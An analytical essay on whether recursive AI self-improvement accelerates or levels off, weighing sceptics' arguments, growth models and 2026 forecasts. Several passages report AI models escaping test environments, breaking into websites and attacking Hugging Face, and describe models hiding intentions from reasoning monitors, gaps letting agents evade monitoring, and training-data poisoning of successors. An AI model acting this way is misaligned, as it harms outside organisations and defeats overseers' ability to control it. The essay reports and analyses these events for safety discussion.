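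Tests are less dependable when someone is trying to hide the harm. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, warn that AI research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence later AI systems, for example by adding training examples that make the next model overlook one kind of security flaw. If the tests didn't include that kind of flaw, the new model would pass them all, and it might then help check its successor's code.

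A change that lowers a score can still be worth keeping. Yampolskiy points out that a system may be unable to guarantee that it will never get worse, even temporarily, if every route to a better design first lowers its performance. An archive of earlier versions makes such routes less risky.

### The case that errors accumulate

Many sceptics think self-improvement will fail for deeper reasons than a few unlucky changes. Hall reported the charge of a "bootstrap fallacy", which refers to the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Yampolskiy adds that critics use it to explain why nobody had achieved sustained recursive self-improvement. The phrase is only a label, but two substantial arguments support it: errors accumulate, and a system cannot correct a fault it cannot detect.

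Yampolskiy's worry that bugs accumulate like mutations is mainly about changes that pass every test because they do no harm yet. Suppose change 12 stops the coding assistant from closing files after it reads them. This is harmless while it reads a dozen files per task. Change 70 lets it read thousands, and it begins to crash on large projects because the computer limits how many files can be open at once. A developer who undoes change 70 removes a useful feature and leaves the fault from change 12 in place.

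The argument about unseen faults is more general. Yampolskiy describes a "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron in the tall tale who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Even a system that starts with a complete understanding of itself may lose that understanding, because each improvement adds complexity faster than it adds insight. The system can't solve this by simulating itself, because a full simulation would leave no memory for recording the result.

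Yampolskiy also points to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. A search over all possible programs therefore cannot have a perfect test for whether a candidate is intelligent.

Several cases support the sceptics. Unnoticed changes accumulated in an early design of Amazon's A-Evolve-Training, and language models trained repeatedly on unfiltered model output can lose rare knowledge in much the same way. Self-play did not teach KataGo to protect large rings of stones, and GPT-5.6 Luna misdiagnosed the problems its own edits had caused.

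The loops that worked avoided these problems without solving them in general. The Darwin Gödel Machine could test new versions by running them on some tasks, so it did not have to simulate or fully understand them. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. A loop usually tests a small edit to a program that already works, and it only has to be right often enough to satisfy the inequality. Yampolskiy accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to programs designed for a specific purpose, though he thinks it is still hard to tell whether a change to them is an improvement.

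STaR and the later version of A-Evolve-Training go back to a trusted starting point in every round, which limits how far bad changes can accumulate. A forgotten bug from three rounds ago does not carry over into the current version. But the loop also has to recreate any useful changes.

An evaluator with information that the system lacks can expose faults that the system cannot detect. The evaluator can be simple, like the scripts that kept ELITE from getting worse.

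The bootstrap fallacy objection is therefore persuasive against a system that is the only judge of its own changes, but none of the most successful self-improvement loops relies on such a system.

Yampolskiy also asks whether some parts of a self-improving system must never change, and compares them to stretches of DNA that stay the same in many related species. The cases suggest that the evaluator is the best part to keep fixed, at least while the system is crude. STOP's scoring formula and the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests stayed fixed, and EURISKO needed a protected core. But keeping the evaluator fixed also preserves its mistakes, so people have to revise it as the system finds ways around it.

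The cases don't rule out a slow buildup of hidden harm, because most of the runs were short. If harmful changes were rare, all 41 versions that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept on SWE-bench could easily have been free of them, but a company that accepts thousands of AI-written changes would be much less likely to avoid them.

### Would people stop after early failures?

People can also end a self-improvement loop that would otherwise continue. If crude systems fail in alarming ways, their developers might shut the loop down long before it produces anything more capable. Events in 2026 gave some evidence about whether developers would do this.

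From July onwards, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported that models had done things during testing that their developers had not planned or had prohibited. Some models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without significant consequences, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says Anthropic found intrusions into three organisations by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. The companies did not always disclose these failures quickly. Google disclosed in September, after a newspaper inquired, what its Gemini model had done in May.

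After an agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. It then resumed training under tighter controls but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began building a system to warn people within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, which would require 20% more computing power. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* describes the slowdown as unusual for OpenAI. Before the attack, the company had often run several tests at once, and employees struggled to keep up with the data.

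In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training again, for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October.

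The new monitoring system may not be enough. It reads a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's research from 2025 found that a model that knows about such monitoring can learn to hide its intentions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

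These episodes suggest that visible failures lead companies to pause, improve their safeguards and continue. That may be good engineering if the repairs work, but it makes early failures unlikely to end the process by themselves. A failure that caused serious harm might bring a stronger reaction, but nobody would respond to a fault they hadn't noticed.

Competition makes a longer stop harder. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Many people who work on the loop thus want the option to slow it down but doubt that one company can do this by itself.

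On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. He considered six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

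The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained one for research on future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

Outsiders can do little to check these commitments. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, says that both the original training date and the new one come only from Anthropic, which alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, in a document for investors before its stock market listing. The article accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. It adds that the 14-day rule exempts safety research, so the company decides which projects have to wait.

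Even a genuine six-week delay may have little effect on the overall pace. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its model's median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The delay holds up one training run while Anthropic's other research continues, including research that uses its existing models.

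A waiting period interferes more directly with the self-improvement loop because it delays when each new model can help build the next. Lifland projects that the 14-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading companies, which the group expects would add about two months. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, since reducing the risk to a very low level would probably take many years.

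## Whether gains build on each other or level off

A self-improvement loop can reject every harmful change and still stall because it runs out of helpful ones. Its gain ratio (each cycle's improvement divided by the one before) shows whether gains are growing or shrinking. Suppose the first cycle adds 10 points to a system's starting level. At a constant gain ratio of 0.5, the next cycles add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, and the total gain never passes 20. At a ratio of 1, every cycle adds another 10 points. At 1.2, the tenth cycle adds about 52.

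| Gain ratio | Total gain after 3 cycles | After 10 cycles | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 36 | 260 | No limit |

When the ratio is below 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by (1 − ratio). After three cycles, a loop that will level off at 100 points is only 3 points behind one that will never level off. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size in many experiments, so three or four cycles are weak evidence of where a loop will end up.

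The ratio also depends on the scale. A program that gains 200 Elo points in every cycle has a gain ratio of 1 on the Elo scale. But its odds of beating a fixed opponent roughly triple each cycle, so its gain ratio in odds is about 3. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the same point about chess programs, whose progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and argues that neither scale is clearly the right one. On a percentage score, gains have to shrink as the score approaches 100%, even if the system is still improving just as fast.

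### How the gains changed in each case

Nobody built a Gödel machine, so it has no row in the table. The AutoML and language model cases have several rows because their loops behaved differently.

| Loop | Length of run | How the gains changed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Several years | No regular score, but progress eventually stopped |
| AlphaGo Zero | 40 days | Superhuman within days, with no clear end to its progress |
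| Learned optimizers that trained each other | 10 days | Slow at first, then faster |
| A-Evolve-Training | 4 rounds | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on the leaderboard |
| Self-Refine, using given words | 3 rewrites | 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 4 rounds | 4.0, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points |
| STOP with GPT-4 | Up to 10 rounds | Rose over three rounds, but later ideas were mostly refinements |
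| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 iterations | 30 points in all on SWE-bench, with some setbacks |
| ELITE, its successor | 5 accepted changes | 21.7 points, then 5 from the next four together |
| AI research at Anthropic | About 2.5 years | Roughly twice as fast in the last year, by METR's estimate |

Gains can build on each other and still shrink. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, early gains helped produce later ones, but in most of the short runs the gains got smaller.

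Self-play and the learned optimizers kept improving the longest. Both had plentiful scores from outside the system, and both changed the weights of the networks performing the task. A loop that rewrites only its scaffold has less room to improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an agent could redesign its scaffold every few seconds, but would soon reach the limit of what a scaffold can do for an unchanged model.

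Gains can resume after a long pause, though. The hyper agent that edited its own instructions went almost 60 steps without progress and then made its largest gain. Someone who had watched it for 50 steps could reasonably have concluded that it would not improve further.

### Yudkowsky's *k* and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky had used the nuclear pile before his argument with Christiano. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he used *k*, the pile's multiplication factor, to ask how much further improvement an AI gets from investing its improved abilities in improving itself. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time a cycle takes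 can therefore matter as much as the size of the gain.

Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, only starting with a simple process before a complicated one. He set out three possibilities:

- **A fizzle, with *k* below 1.** Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so a million copies of a brilliant scientist achieve only a little more than one.
- **A combustion, with *k* slightly above 1.** The world economy already grows by reinvesting its gains. AI gradually speeds this up, perhaps until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.
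- **An explosion, with *k* well above 1 on short cycles.** An AI improves its own software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, and soon leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion was human evolution, in which later gains in intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially more selection than earlier ones. He called his own version of this argument incredibly oversimplified.

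In a 2022 exchange with Soares, Christiano denied that *k* passing 1 is a sharp threshold. As he understood the opposing view, an early AI improves some parts of its design but stalls because it still depends on people for the rest, until one innovation pushes *k* above 1 and it no longer needs them. Christiano thought that people and AI together would have a *k* above 1 well before any takeoff. People already improve AI, and he expected AI to take over parts of that work while people still added value elsewhere, so the pace would rise gradually. He therefore thought forecasters could estimate the speed of a takeoff from the speed of ordinary AI research. Soares replied that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused the threshold for self-improvement with others, such as whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, but he still expected sharp thresholds of some sort.

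Events since then fit Christiano's account of the beginning better. AI researchers' tools went from completing lines of code to running experiments, and no single innovation made people unnecessary. But a gradual start can lead to fast change. By November 2026 Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months AI would cause mass deaths or the overthrow of a government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

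### How quickly discoveries get harder

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a model from economics to make the disagreement more exact. It considers the case where AI can do all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest discoveries are gone, so the next doubling takes more research.

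In Eth and Davidson's simplest example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. That takes two months, after which there are two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers and takes three months, and the third needs 18 and takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, the second needs three and takes a month and a half. Every doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time.

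The parameter *r* expresses this as one number. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, then

*length of one doubling / length of the previous doubling* = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. Epoch AI has estimated *r* for several fields by comparing improvements in their algorithms with growth in research effort, and Eth and Davidson quote its central figures. The last column follows from the formula.

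| Field | Estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | 77% |
| Solving logical constraints (SAT) | 3.5 | 61% |

The estimates are too uncertain to show whether gains would build on each other or level off. Epoch's estimate of *r* for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both outcomes. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power every year, so the method may credit them with discoveries that depended on the added computing power. For language models, the most relevant field, Eth and Davidson had only preliminary evidence that *r* is at least as high as for image recognition.

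Progress can be fast even if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Five doublings would still take about 300 days and improve software roughly 30-fold.

Fixed computing power could turn acceleration into a slowdown, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, twice as many AI researchers with the same chips would produce only 41% more research. With an *r* of 1.4, each doubling would then take 16% more time than the last, instead of 18% less.

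Forethought answers that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that compute fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the acceleration would return. This is plausible for experiments on small models, but their results can mislead. Anthropic's agents produced a safety result that did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

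Training a new model also takes time, possibly months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows why this matters with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the cycles to keep shrinking towards zero. If no cycle can take less than three months, there are at most four a year, and infinite progress in a finite time is impossible however large the gain from each cycle. Progress could still accelerate for a while, settle at a much faster steady rate and finally level off. The paper also proves that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will keep accelerating, unless one assumes the shape of the growth curve in advance.

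### Work that AI does not speed up

These models begin when AI can do all of the research. Until then, Amdahl's law makes gains shrink quickly. If 80% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes only about 3.6 times faster. Two further tenfold improvements in that 80% would raise the overall speedup to only about 4.8 times and then 5 times.

By contrast, each additional share of the work that AI takes over adds more speed than the last. If AI works ten times as fast as people, automating 80% of the work gives a 3.6-fold speed-up, automating 90% gives 5.3, and automating all of it gives 10. The overall speed-up therefore depends heavily on whether AI can take over what people still do, such as choosing research directions.

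METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster researchers must work to produce that speedup. She had no part in METR's assessment and did not see its redacted evidence. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. New methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

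This roughly matches what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls, users of its best internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own speed badly and Cotra's result depends on assumed weights. Her last step also implies that if ideas keep getting harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing, or progress will slow down again.

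### Lambert's case for growing friction

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are already helping to improve models, but he expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve in hindsight. He thinks a takeoff needs a closed loop in which each model improves its successor by a larger amount than the time before, without losing efficiency, and he expects friction to undermine all of these conditions.

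Lambert gives three reasons. First, agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance. Second, adding more agents brings diminishing returns, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas and someone has to direct them. Many researchers can keep three or four agents busy, fewer can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Third, though he considers this a minor obstacle, people will still compete for money and chips inside companies, and leaders will not give unsupervised agents billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

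Some of his evidence is weak. He recalls that AutoML attracted great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. AutoML chose among options that people had prepared, whereas current agents write code and run experiments. He also quotes Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who noted that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But patent counts don't measure how useful inventions are, and all of electronic computing was developed after that peak.

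His point about single measures has much better support. In A-Evolve-Training's third round, for example, a large rise in the internal score hardly improved the leaderboard result. There may be a limit on how many agents a person can direct, but it has not stopped growth so far. According to Inc. Russia's report on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute to the prime minister, the average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour workdays of agent work every day, up from about half a workday at the start of 2026.

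The METR assessment supports one part of Lambert's account and counts against another. If researchers work about ten times as fast but models improve only twice as fast, much of the gain is clearly being lost. But Anthropic's progress over the past year was not linear. By METR's measure, its models' benchmark scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). One fast year doesn't refute Lambert's forecast for later years, since he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step.

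*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older sceptical essay, suggested watching whether AI improves faster than the resources spent on it, and whether it moves beyond routine coding. Both signs were absent when the essay appeared, but at Anthropic both now point towards acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The METR assessment changed the AI Futures Project's expectations more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model that predicted the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

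All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down by a substantial amount. They define it as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached the first forecast by several routes:

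| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
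| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree quite well, but the methods are not independent. Most of them use data from one company, and several use the same METR estimate. If that estimate is too high, the dates based on it will all be wrong in the same direction.

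The estimate that AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times could easily be too high. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure for the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI speeds up progress by about 1.3 times. Much of the data also comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents do best.

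The full model's early date may also be unreliable. Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate and read the forecast from the rest. But the model had given such a match less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong. They looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, its forecast moved later.

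The group's views have changed quickly before. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight further change and somewhat more confidence. Three months later, a single assessment moved the forecast by a year or more. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but a change this large suggests that the next assessment could move it again.

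The strongest support for the forecast is that METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's caveat that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding, so outsiders can't compare it with Lambert's reasons for expecting friction. The AI Security Institute also thinks AI could speed up progress considerably in 2027, but it writes in its letter that shortages of computing power and new training data, and models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

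Mowshowitz found the METR assessment unsurprising but does not accept the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to large differences in the arrival date.
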